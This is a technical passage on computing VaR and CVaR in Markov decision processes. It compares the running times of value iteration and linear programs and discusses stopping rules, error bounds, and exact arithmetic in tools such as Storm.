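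The running time of value iteration is harder to predict. The FireWire model has more than ten times as many states as the widest grid and a VaR four times as high, yet it took 3 seconds, while the grid took 221. The likely reason is that the polygons for FireWire have fewer corners. Fewer than 1% of its actions have a random outcome, and its worst runs are hardly longer than the average, so there is little to trade off. In the grid, an action has three possible outcomes on average. Doubling the grid's width from 16 to 32 doubles the number of states and nearly doubles the VaR, but it makes the running time twenty times as long.

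Another experiment supports this explanation. Meggendorfer built a model in which the system moves along a line and can gamble on doubling its position, at a 10% risk of halving it. He then lowered the CVaR level to one in a million. The VaR and CVaR jumped wherever the best policy gave up the gamble, and they climbed steeply at the smallest levels, so the algorithm computed many more steps. But each later step took much less time, because one policy was best for every trade-off and most polygons had shrunk to a single corner. The linear programs took over half an hour for just one CVaR level.

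Every step in these models costs 1, so the experiments don't show how large costs would affect the solvers. With step costs of up to c, the program has to store the last c polygons for every state. If the same models had costs in the thousands, memory could become a problem for value iteration too.

### Stopping rules and error bounds

Hahn and Hartmanns' tool stops value iteration on a level when the last round changed no value by more than 10⁻⁶. This rule does not bound the distance from the true value. Suppose a zero-cost step succeeds with probability 10⁻⁷, fails for good with probability 10⁻⁷, and otherwise repeats. The true probability of eventual success is 1/2. Value iteration starting from 0 would raise the estimate to 10⁻⁷ in the first round and then stop, because the change is below 10⁻⁶.

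The tool can also choose the largest budget itself, adding levels until a whole level produces no change above 10⁻⁶. If each repetition in the example uses 1 unit of budget, the tool would stop after one level, although the probability keeps rising over the next tens of millions of levels. A planner who cares about the far tail should therefore fix the budget in advance.

Interval iteration avoids the first problem by computing a lower and an upper estimate together and stopping only when they are close. In the example, the estimates after one round would be about 0 and about 1, so the program would continue. Storm's 2018 tests used this method with a proved error of at most 10⁻⁶ for a single budget question. Errors on one level carry over to the next, so each level needs a much smaller error than the final result. With a budget of 7,793, an overall error of 10⁻⁶ allows each level an error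 of only about 1.3·10⁻¹⁰. Even the proved bound is too large for a policy that may fail at most once in a million runs, so the planner would have to request a smaller one.

Meggendorfer proves that both of his algorithms return the optimal CVaR, but the proof assumes exact arithmetic, and Gurobi, which solves his linear programs, uses rounded numbers. He also found that value iteration runs faster if it merges polygon corners that lie very close together. He conjectures that the resulting error can be bounded.

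Storm can also calculate with exact fractions, using policy iteration, which improves a policy step by step until no change of action makes it better. This eliminates rounding error, so Storm can decide cases where a probability exactly equals the required value. However, the fractions can become enormously long when the model has cycles and the budget is large.
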